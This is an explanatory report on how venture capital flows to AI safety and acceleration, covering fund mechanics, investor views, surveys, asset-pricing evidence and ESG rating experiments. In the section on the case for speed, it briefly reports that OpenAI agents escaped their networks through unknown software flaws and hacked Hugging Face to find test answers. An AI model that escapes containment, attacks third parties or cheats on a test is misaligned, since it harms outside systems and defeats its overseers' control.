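# Investor beliefs about AI risk and the flow of venture capital to safety and acceleration

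## How venture capital works, and what counts as a safety or an acceleration investment

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for part ownership. In 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) companies received 65% of the venture money invested in the United States, according to NVCA (2026), the yearbook of the industry's trade association. Much of it went to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

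Investors disagree about the likely effects of the AI development they fund. Some think advanced AI could cause enormous harm through misuse, through accidents, or because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Others hold that faster AI development is good on balance and that precaution should not slow it, a view known as acceleration. This disagreement raises three questions: what investors believe about the risk, where their money goes and whether it would have gone elsewhere if they had believed something else, and whether investments made because of those beliefs change anything at the companies. An investment is belief-driven if its target, size or terms would have been different had the investor held other views about AI risk. This test is demanding because it depends on what the investor would otherwise have done.

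### From limited partner to company

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years with an option to extend. The money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, foundations, state investment funds and rich families. The venture firm is the general partner and chooses which companies to invest in. Limited partners stay out of day-to-day decisions. They are liable for the fund's debts only up to the amount they contributed or promised, according to a glossary by staff of the US securities regulator (SEC, 2024).

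The firm typically charges 2% of the committed money each year and keeps 20% of the profits. NVCA gives the example of a fund that turns $100 million into $300 million: the firm takes about $40 million of the gain, and the limited partners end up with about $260 million. In a typical successful fund, the best one to three investments may return more than all the others combined. So a venture partner who privately worries about AI still has a strong reason not to miss the next giant AI company, and would have to explain missing it to limited partners who invested to earn a return.

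A lot of AI investment happens outside this chain. Angel investors are wealthy individuals who put their own money into young companies and answer to no one for their choices. Large corporations also invest directly. According to NVCA, deals with at least one corporate investor made up 57.7% of the value of American venture deals in 2025. A corporate investor often has an interest in the company besides the return on its investment. Nvidia, for example, designs the chips used to train most large models and holds stakes in many of its customers.

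### Rounds, valuations and votes

Companies raise money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, and the money tends to come from friends, angels and early-stage funds. By Series A the company usually has some customers. Series B and C pay for expansion, and later rounds go to businesses, many of which could already sell shares to the public. One lead investor normally negotiates the price and takes a board seat, and the others join on the same terms. The letters are a loose guide to the size of a round, because prices have climbed at every stage and AI labs have raised sums in early rounds that were once typical of stock-market listings.

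Investors and the company set the price of a round by agreeing on a valuation. If a fund invests $10 million in a company valued at $40 million beforehand (the pre-money valuation), the company is worth $50 million afterwards (post-money) and the fund owns 20%. If the company then raises another $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million, the new investor gets 20% of a $250 million company and the first fund's share shrinks to 16%. That 16% is worth $40 million on paper, four times what the fund paid. The fund gets cash only when it sells its shares, generally because another company buys the business or the business lists on a stock exchange.

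Headline valuations also tend to exceed what companies are worth. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value. The usual method multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, which overstates a company's value because the older shares lack protections that the newest ones carry.

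Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. If the company is sold for a low price, preferred holders get their money back first. Preferred stock often comes with a board seat and vetoes over major decisions, such as new fundraising, an acquisition or a change to the company's charter. Common stock usually carries an ordinary vote for directors.

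A company can separate votes from ownership by creating shares that have no vote or by giving one holder far more votes than its investment would normally carry. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, has done both. One class of its stock, meant for strategic business partners, generally has no vote, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Its seven co-founders also hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An investor's influence over a lab therefore depends on the kind of shares it holds as well as the number.

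### Who receives the money

In a primary purchase, the company issues new shares and receives the cash. In a secondary purchase, an existing shareholder sells to someone else and the company receives nothing. News reports often describe both with just an amount and a valuation, which makes them easy to confuse. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a $6.6 billion tender, an organised offer to buy shares from existing holders, at a valuation of $500 billion. The money went to the shareholders who sold, so it was not new funding for research.

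American rules encourage venture funds to buy shares directly from companies. Under the legal definition set out by SEC staff, a venture capital fund may keep no more than 20% of its money in "non-qualifying" investments, which generally include shares bought from existing shareholders. Specialised funds and large financial institutions do much of this secondary buying.

Even after a primary purchase, a company may not be free to spend all the money as it chooses. A cloud provider can invest billions in an AI company that has committed to spend most of the sum on computing from that provider. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of the value of AI deals in 2025 involved some version of this arrangement. The company does get computing to train its models, but it can't spend that money on, say, a larger safety team.

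### Four groups of companies

Companies that attract AI money fall into four rough groups, according to what they make and how they present themselves.

| Group | What the companies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-branded labs | Build frontier models and present safety as their reason for existing | Safe Superintelligence |
| Other frontier labs | Build frontier models for a broader or more commercial purpose | OpenAI |
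| Safety suppliers | Sell testing, monitoring, security or interpretability (methods for working out what happens inside a model) and build no frontier models | Irregular, which tests the security of AI models |
| Companies that only use AI | Build products with AI and no frontier models | Tempus, which applies AI to medical data |

"Safety investment" most obviously means money put into the first or third group, but it can also mean money that somebody invests because they worry about the risk, whatever the company does. Investments often fit only one of these meanings. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded and which has no product. The lab said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve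 months. Judged by the company receiving the money, this is a safety investment. But Nvidia profits when labs buy more computing power, so the deal makes commercial sense whether or not anybody at Nvidia worries about AI.

Acceleration investments do not form a separate category, because nearly every AI company can help speed up AI progress. An investor who wants faster progress might back a frontier lab, a chip maker or a medical software firm whose subscriptions help pay for the next model. These count as acceleration investments only because of the investor's motive, which lists of deals do not include.

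### Why the sorting is contested

The line between the first two groups depends as much on branding as on history. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI is now in the second group because of how it has changed, and some people would put it in a different group.

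Safety-branded labs are awkward to classify because they build the technology their founders warn about. Anthropic is the clearest case. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Defenders of such labs reply that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be among those who build it. Whether funding such a lab adds to the danger depends largely on how much the extra competitor speeds up everybody else. If the effect is small, the money buys influence and safety research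 with little added danger, but if it is large, the same money may make AI more dangerous.

The safety research that labs do can also improve their products, so it doesn't settle whether an investment in a lab counts as safety or acceleration. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues wrote that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

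In a count of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 concerned better ways of using human feedback and 19 concerned interpretability. None dealt with controlling models that might be working against their developers, or with the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The count stops in mid-2024 and omits unpublished research, so it is a poor guide to the labs' current work. It does suggest that an investor who gives a lab money "for safety" should expect much of it to go to safety work that also makes models more useful, unless the terms require otherwise.

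Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with capability tests. They scored a set of language models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one score for general capability. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on tests that the field treats as measures of safety. Among chat models, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1% for two common tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the alignment tests were about as close to capability tests as capability tests are to each other. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its alignment score rise and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

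How much follows from this depends on what one means by alignment. Ren and colleagues set out the arguments for and against counting alignment as safety work, and trust neither side's intuitions. The argument against is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them mostly trains it to be clever. The argument for is that what a model can do differs from whether anyone can direct it, and a model might keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goals. The two tests measure which answers a judge prefers, so they bear mainly on the first argument. They would be unlikely to detect a capable model that pleased its users and hid its aims, which is the case that worries many safety researchers most.

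Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a more useful test: whether a piece of work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. They divide safety research into four areas: withstanding attacks and unusual situations, spotting hazards, making models themselves less hazardous, and reducing risks in the surrounding system. Work in any of these areas can backfire if it advances capabilities just as fast. Applied to companies, the test favours safety suppliers insofar as they build no frontier models. But a supplier whose testing lets a lab release its next model sooner advances both safety and capabilities, and nobody has a good way to measure the net effect.

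### How a view of AI risk enters an investment

An investor may use a view about risk as a forecast of returns. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports an optimistic version from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safe models will also sell. An investor who believes this and cares only about money has reason to invest in Anthropic, while one who thinks caution merely slows a company down has reason to invest in a competitor. Both act on a return motive, because they choose the company they expect to earn more. Such forecasts can leave out much of the harm to other people. A shareholder can lose no more than the stake, so harm to others affects the forecast only if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for the company.

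Investors can also have a values motive, choosing a company because it advances safety, or speed, even if they expect a lower return. For example, an investor might put $100,000 into a safety supplier with an expected return of 10% a year when an equally risky company offers 15%. After ten years, the investor would expect to have about $145,000 less. Anthropic warns its shareholders of a similar cost. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and NDTV Profit reports that its prospectus mentions delaying or abandoning opportunities for the sake of that purpose. Angels and foundations can choose to accept lower returns, but a fund manager invests other people's money and needs limited partners who have agreed to this.

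The last way is to buy shares for their votes, to elect directors or block a decision, or for their profits, to give them to safety research. For these plans, the details of the purchase matter more than the company's branding. Shares bought from an existing shareholder can provide profits and sometimes votes without giving the lab new money, which suits an investor who thinks the lab is dangerous but likely to succeed. Non-voting shares are useful only for the profits. A venture fund's profits go mostly to its limited partners, so a venture partner who hopes to fund safety work with the gains can promise only the firm's cut, or part of it.

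## What investors say about AI risk, and what prices can show

Investors seldom publish a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They express their views in essays, interviews, surveys and pledges, and many own shares in AI companies or are trying to raise money for a fund, which may influence what they say. Prices are less affected by posturing because buyers have money at stake, but it is harder to tell which belief a price reflects.

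### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known investor's case for acceleration in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that human intelligence has produced nearly everything that makes life better, so machines that add to it should improve nearly everything too. He considers the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it has no desires of its own. To explain why the fear is popular, he compares it to American Prohibition, when sincere reformers gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban. He says people who honestly fear AI likewise give cover to companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. He worries most that China will get ahead, and his answer is to build faster. In *The Techno-Optimist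 Manifesto*, published that October, he added that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented. His firm has since argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate the development of models.

The argument against delay depends mostly on the claim about desires. If AI can't be dangerous without wanting something, delay has only downsides. But people who worry about losing control of AI usually fear that a system trained to finish a task will get around whatever stands in its way, including the people supervising it, not that it will come to hate anyone. This has now happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used unknown software flaws to escape their networks and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan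 Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Such an incident is far from extinction, but it is hard to square with the idea that software without desires does only what its owners choose.

Andreessen's point about lives lost to delay still holds despite this objection. But if there is a serious chance of catastrophe, those lives must be weighed against how much a delay would reduce that chance. Some investors who fear catastrophe also share his doubts about stopping AI development. Mike McCormick, who runs a nonprofit and a venture fund devoted to AI safety and security, thinks a pause is infeasible because an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

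### Safety as something to sell

Other investors deny that anybody has to choose between safety and growth. The venture firm Lightspeed, which owns shares in Anthropic, argues this in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025), drawing on its history with cybersecurity companies. One of them, Rubrik, built security into its data backup product early. When ransomware attacks spread, Rubrik's customers could restore their systems in minutes, and the company's annual revenue later passed $1 billion. Lightspeed expects the same pattern in AI. It argues that the lab with the most reliable models should win the largest contracts, because a finance chief won't let a model close the books if it might produce made-up figures.

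Lightspeed's evidence is Anthropic's growth. Claude Code, its programming tool, reached annualised revenue of $500 million within three months, and the company won an American government contract worth up to $200 million. These figures show that customers wanted the product, but not how much of the demand came from reliability and how much from Claude's coding ability. Lightspeed offers no comparison with a similar lab that took less care. Lightspeed also has a financial interest in the answer, since it owns shares in several companies that sell AI security and monitoring.

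Even if Lightspeed is right about contracts, customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't corrupt its records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the chance that some future model kills people with no connection to the bank.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in safety suppliers. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he says AI safety must become a profitable industry because philanthropy and regulation won't be enough. He compares AI with aviation, where about five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes because decades of safety work have made flying feel routine. But he says profit alone is unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He argues that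 those threats require public money and cooperation between governments.

Insurance might help the market discipline AI companies a little more, since an insurer that has to pay for AI accidents would charge careless companies higher premiums. Ralston's fund has backed a firm that develops insurance standards for AI agents. But the worst accidents may be too big to insure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Premiums could therefore make companies more careful about moderate harms while having almost no effect on the danger that worries Ralston most.

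### Investors who fear catastrophe

Mike McCormick was a partner at a large venture firm until 2022. He left because he thought that AI could change society far more than his industry assumed, and that venture investments were too narrow a tool for dealing with it. His next organisation, Halcyon, began as a nonprofit that makes grants and helps start safety organisations, and later added a venture fund. In The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*, recorded when Anthropic was worth about $170 billion, he compares AI to an asteroid. He argues that governments would spend enormous sums on prevention if astronomers put the chance of a devastating impact at 10% or 20%. He thinks people at AI labs would give similar odds for an AI catastrophe, yet he estimates that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on reducing the danger as on making AI more capable.

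McCormick's figure of about 20% is a guess at what thirty randomly chosen lab employees would say. The interviewer added that it matched the mood at an Anthropic happy hour. This is weak evidence of what lab staff believe, and it doesn't show what investors in general believe. McCormick's remarks about price are more useful. He said he owned no shares in any lab, but would in theory buy Anthropic at its valuation at the time. He could think that AI had a substantial chance of ending in disaster and still think the shares were fairly priced.

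Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, buys shares in companies whose technology he thinks could cause human extinction. He says most venture capitalists dismiss the danger because they almost never meet a startup that might do more harm than good. He could not remember having this worry about any company outside AI, though he said he might have forgotten some. An investor who has judged a thousand companies harmless or better will start with a strong presumption in favour of the next one, and Tallinn thinks this presumption is too strong for them to treat AI as an exception. He recalled an event in San Francisco where the heads of large technology companies talked about wanting to create lots of externalities, as if effects on other people could only be good. He also suggested a financial motive, since fund managers who admit to being unsure whether their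 companies will help or harm the world will find it harder to raise money.

This is one investor's account of why others disagree with him, and Andreessen's stated reasons don't depend on any track record of harmless startups. Some venture capitalists also reject the premise and think their industry has funded something harmful, usually citing social media. Still, the explanation fits how the job works, and McCormick's career suggests another mechanism. At his old firm he had to convince an investment committee, which is hard to do for unconventional ideas, and he eventually left. If worried partners tend to leave, those who remain will look more sceptical even though nobody has changed their mind.

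### Surveys and pledges

Between September 2025 and February 2026, three organisations that promote responsible investment, Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute, surveyed 56 venture investors and interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners, who together managed more than $500 billion. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that over 90% of those surveyed saw major investment opportunities in infrastructure for responsible AI, such as tools for checking and governing AI systems. About 73% expected companies with better data and AI practices to do better financially, as did 83% of investors with more than five years' experience.

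The respondents were volunteers. When 50 had answered, Reframe Venture used its newsletter to invite "all VCs" to take part, hoping to reach 100. Investors with no interest in responsible AI were presumably less likely to read the newsletter or spend ten minutes on the form. The organisers also want the market for responsible AI to grow, and Reframe Venture offers investors training and a tool for assessing companies. The headline numbers therefore probably overstate the industry's enthusiasm. Even with a random sample of 56, the 73% figure would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

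"Responsible AI" covers different issues from catastrophic risk. The topics listed in Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* include firms' ability to check AI companies, the origin of training data, regulation and the expectations of limited partners, but not catastrophe. The closest result is that 84% of respondents worried about AI disempowering its human users, but Oliver Nixon, who led the research, describes this in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* as an operational challenge and a social risk that makes businesses slower to adopt AI. Investors could give the same answers whether they think extinction is absurd or likely.

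In an earlier study, researchers spoke to 26 large limited partners, and three out of four saw significant long-term investment risk in the side effects of data and AI, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. The article names bias, data licensing, privacy, misinformation and AI systems making things up as specific risks. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Neither investor survey produced a comparable estimate.

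Only 14% of the 56 respondents, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. UK Private Capital (2026), a trade association, also reports that fewer than half include responsible AI in due diligence, the checks a firm makes before it invests. If most of them really thought that good practice predicts profit, one would expect them to look for it. Part of the explanation may be a lack of skill, since 27% said they had enough expertise on AI, compared with 74% on environmental and social issues generally. Another part may be that agreeing with a survey statement does not commit them to anything.

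Pledges have a similar weakness. In 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of investors and technology executives, worked with the US Commerce Department on voluntary commitments for venture firms. Dozens of firms signed, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures and Lux Capital, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*. The commitments were to consider responsible AI during due diligence and to encourage their companies to set up internal governance, test products for safety and be open about how they make decisions. No one could enforce the commitments, and venture firms seldom control the companies they invest in. Axios noted that the effort was partly meant to head off regulation that some investors thought would hurt their returns.

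The 2026 survey gives a rough idea of the industry's progress on responsible AI. More than two years after the pledge, most respondents still did not include it in due diligence. Respondents answered anonymously, so the survey can't show whether the signatories kept the pledge.

### Why Anthropic's share price says little about extinction

In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective public investors in its S-1 that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Even so, CBS News reported that the listing was expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

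Investors did not necessarily disbelieve the warning. Companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, and experienced investors read long lists of them all the time. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misalignment as an everyday engineering problem. Anthropic also gave no figure for its safety spending, though it had earlier said that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety during one sample week in July. Investors who took notice tended to treat the danger as a commercial question. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research says that the more immediate issue is what misbehaving models mean for the company's ability to grow.

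There is also a mathematical reason why we can learn so little from the share price. Suppose that, if people are still alive next year, a bond will pay $100 and a share will pay $150 on average. For simplicity, assume there is no ordinary interest and buyers care only about average payouts.

| | Payout if people survive | Price with no risk of extinction | Price with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
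| Bond | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| Share | $150 | $150 | $135 |

A 10% chance of extinction lowers the prices of a share and a bond by a tenth each, so a share worth 1.5 bonds is still worth 1.5 bonds. A buyer who expects that risk and a buyer who thinks extinction is impossible will therefore agree on how many bonds to swap for a share, as long as they agree about what happens if people survive. Fear of extinction gives the first buyer no financial reason to sell Anthropic and buy a supermarket chain, because the supermarket chain would be worthless too if everyone died. Mowshowitz made the same point about Anthropic's own securities, saying that if AI kills everyone, the stock and the bond "perform identically".

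Andrews and Farboodi (2025) prove in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the probability of extinction cancels out of the ratio of two assets' prices. Let M be the value investors place today on an extra dollar in some possible future, and let Y be what an asset pays in that future. The asset's price is the average of M × Y over all possible futures. M is zero after extinction because nobody is left to spend a dollar. If the probability of extinction is p, the price is therefore (1 − p) times the average over the futures in which people survive. Dividing one asset's price by another's cancels the (1 − p).

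The result covers only outcomes that make every asset worthless, and most AI disasters would not. A serious accident that led to lawsuits and new laws would reduce Anthropic's value more than a supermarket's, so relative prices can reflect that kind of risk. The result also requires the two assets to pay out on the same date. If the chance of extinction is 2% every year, people have a 98% chance of surviving one year but only about a 55% chance of surviving thirty, so assets that pay out far in the future lose much more of their value.

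Extinction risk should therefore affect interest rates, the terms on which people exchange money now for money later. Buyers need a higher return to save for a year they may not live to see. The bond in the table earns nothing at a price of $100, but gives them that higher return, 11%, at $90.

### What interest rates show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this reasoning into a way of reading expectations about AI from bond markets. They use a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

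r = ρ + σg

Here ρ measures how much people prefer having money now, and it rises with their chance of dying. The economy's expected growth rate is g, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so they lend less and interest rates rise.

Expecting advanced AI should have a large effect on real interest rates. An earlier essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, from January 2023, sets ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Economic growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for what advanced AI might bring about, gives 31%. By the same formula, a 2% annual chance of extinction with ordinary growth would raise the rate from 3% to 5%. But the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded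 that either investors did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades, or markets were badly mistaken.

Decent evidence supports the link with growth. In the 2023 paper, countries' real interest rates tended to be higher when faster growth followed, and rates also rose with professional forecasters' expectations of growth. The link with extinction rests almost entirely on theory. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of interest rates and existential risk and found essentially none, so they relied on research about individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened people's lives also led them to save more and spend more on education. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but people who die of a disease leave behind heirs and a functioning economy, and extinction would leave neither.

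Stock prices would be a worse guide. Chow and colleagues point out that a boom raises companies' profits but also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today, so it is unclear whether good news about AI should raise share prices. Interest rates have a different weakness. They rise when investors expect either abundance or extinction, so a high rate could mean that investors expect one, the other or some of each. Rates also move for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), for instance, describe a Federal Reserve governor's argument that tariffs were pushing the economy's underlying interest rate down.

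Since 2023 the evidence from interest rates has become less clear. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates. A later Reuters column suggested that long-term bonds might finally be adjusting to the AI boom. It attributed the movement mainly to heavy spending on AI and partly to oil prices, neither of which has much to do with fear of catastrophe.

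Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how American government bond yields moved when labs released new models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays out, so it is an interest rate set by the market. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. If new models made investors expect either a boom or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

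To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Within 15 trading days of a release, movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. Over the longer window the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck. They then sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, where it was unlikely to be chance over either window. The result held when any single release was removed, but removing certain groups of two or three made it statistically insignificant. The windows also overlap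 a lot, since more than half of the dates fall in 2025.

In the simplest model, the fall means that each release lowered either expected growth in people's spending by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to almost 3 points. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least about 3%, or roughly a 60% chance over thirty years. It is hard to believe that typical bond buyers thought the chance was anywhere near that high in 2022.

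Andrews and Farboodi could partly test the explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should not change the ratio of their prices. For longer-dated bonds, this ratio did change around the releases, so changing odds of extinction can't be the whole explanation, though those odds may still have changed.

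Several other explanations for the fall in yields don't require investors to have lost faith in AI. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth makes American government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields would fall as investors took this into account. But if this were the main explanation, the cost of insuring against an American default should have moved around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sustained change in it.

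*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or modify, and rose around releases of open models, which anybody can download. It would be hard to explain both movements by faster AI progress alone.

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI does most human work and the gains go largely to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and push interest rates down. In the version summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. If he is right, long-term bond yields could hardly move even if investors expected AI to transform the economy and some feared extinction,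 so yields would not reliably show what investors believe about AI.

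## Experiments on how investors and founders choose

An investor who turns down a cautious AI company may expect it to earn less, or may not care about caution. Researchers can't separate these motives using surveys or share prices, and deal databases leave out the companies that investors considered and rejected. Experiments can do better because the researcher controls what the investor sees. So far economists have run them on environmental and social goals, but nobody seems to have published one on AI safety, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

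### How a profile-rating experiment works

Economists developed the method to study discrimination by employers. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (Zhang 2020) brought it to venture capital, and *ESG Aversion* (Zhang and Zou 2025) used it on both sides of the market, with 409 startup founders and 129 venture capitalists in the United States. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the investment industry's shorthand for goals besides profit.

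Each investor read 16 startup profiles that they knew were fictional. A computer randomly chose details such as the founders' universities and the startup's revenue and number of employees. Eight of the startups had an ESG mission and eight sought only profit. Investors were to assume that every startup was in an industry and at a stage they invest in. They rated how profitable each startup could be, how likely it was to want them as an investor, and how likely they were to contact it.

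An algorithm used these ratings to work out how much weight each investor gave to each trait, then scored real startups from partner incubators using those weights. If a well-matched startup was also interested, Zhang and Zou put the two sides in contact, usually within a month. An investor who gave insincere ratings would therefore get worse introductions. This incentive works only if participants trust the algorithm. Founders received a list of ten real investors in their half of the experiment, and on average they thought the chance of satisfactory matches was 75%.

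Because the label is assigned to profiles at random, labelled and unlabelled profiles are alike on average in every other respect, and the same person rates both kinds. A consistent gap between their ratings must therefore come from the label. However, this design relies on a small group of volunteers who may not be typical, so Zhang's 2020 study added a second experiment, which sent made-up pitch emails to more than 17,000 investors around the world. This reached many more people, but opening an email is much less of a commitment than investing.

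### The cost of an ESG label

Investors and founders were both less interested in labelled profiles. The table shows average ratings out of 100 for profit-focused profiles and the change when a profile carried a label. The founders' columns cover only environmental labels.

| Rating | Founders rating investors | Change with an environmental label | Investors rating startups | Change with an ESG label |
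|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in making contact | 60.4 | −3.5 | 60.7 | −3.1 |
| Expected profit | 63.3 | −3.2 | 52.7 | −4.3 |
| Expected interest from the other side | 59.5 | −3.4 | 65.1 | −3.8 |

Contact interest fell by 5.7% among founders and 5.1% among venture capitalists. (Zhang and Zou reported 5.4% for venture capitalists in an October 2025 summary.) Among investors, the penalty for an ESG mission was about 40% as large as the boost from having founders who went to a top university. This modest penalty would matter most to startups that an investor was already unsure about.

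In the first experiment, founders did not penalize every ESG label. A general ESG label lowered their interest in an investor by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. A social label raised interest slightly, and a governance label made almost no difference. But when Zhang and Zou repeated the experiment with 65 founders recruited from Crunchbase, a startup database, the environmental label lowered interest by almost 14 points and the social label by almost 12. These founders were more often men than the first group and less often ran companies with ESG goals, so the size of the penalty depends a lot on which founders are surveyed.

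Zhang and Zou surveyed another 281 founders about why an ESG investor might hurt profits. Founders who expected such investors to impose costly requirements also expected less help from them in making money. Founders who suspected ESG investors were mainly after profit rated them lower than did founders who thought them sincere. An investor who wants to attach safety conditions to AI funding could face both reactions, especially at a company with plenty of other offers.

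### Separating return motives from values motives

The ratings suggest a return motive, since participants expected labelled partners to be less profitable and harder to win over. They don't show whether participants also had a values motive, which could push either way. Zhang and Zou write the difference in interest between a profit-focused profile and an otherwise identical ESG profile as:

gap in interest = w × (gap in expected profit + gap in expected access) + c

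Here "access" means the chance that the other side will want to work with you. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much people rely on what they already believed about such companies, and it shrinks as the profile gives more information. The last term, c, is taste, which is negative if the person likes ESG partners for their own sake, narrowing the gap, and positive if the person dislikes them. The profile ratings measure the total gap and the two belief gaps, but they can't isolate c.

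Zhang and Zou designed a second task to isolate investors' taste for ESG startups. They told participants that one investor would win $1,000. Each investor chose in advance between the full prize and a smaller prize plus further startup recommendations, which were priced at random between $100 and $500. For half of the investors, the recommendations would favour ESG startups among equally good matches. Because this kept expected quality equal, any extra demand for the ESG version should reflect taste.

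In the ordinary group, 24% of investors chose to pay, and the share was 29 percentage points higher in the ESG group. Zhang and Zou estimate that investors valued favouring ESG startups at about $187. Founders faced a similar choice with a $500 prize, and 44% paid for an ordinary list of investors, compared with about 58% for a list that favoured ESG investors.

The direction of the investors' result is more trustworthy than its size. Only 59 investors did this task, because Zhang and Zou added it after the first wave of recruitment. The true difference could plausibly be from about 5 to 53 percentage points. The $187 comes from dividing the estimated appeal of the ESG version by the estimated deterrent effect of each extra dollar. Allowing for differences between the investors raises it to about $260.

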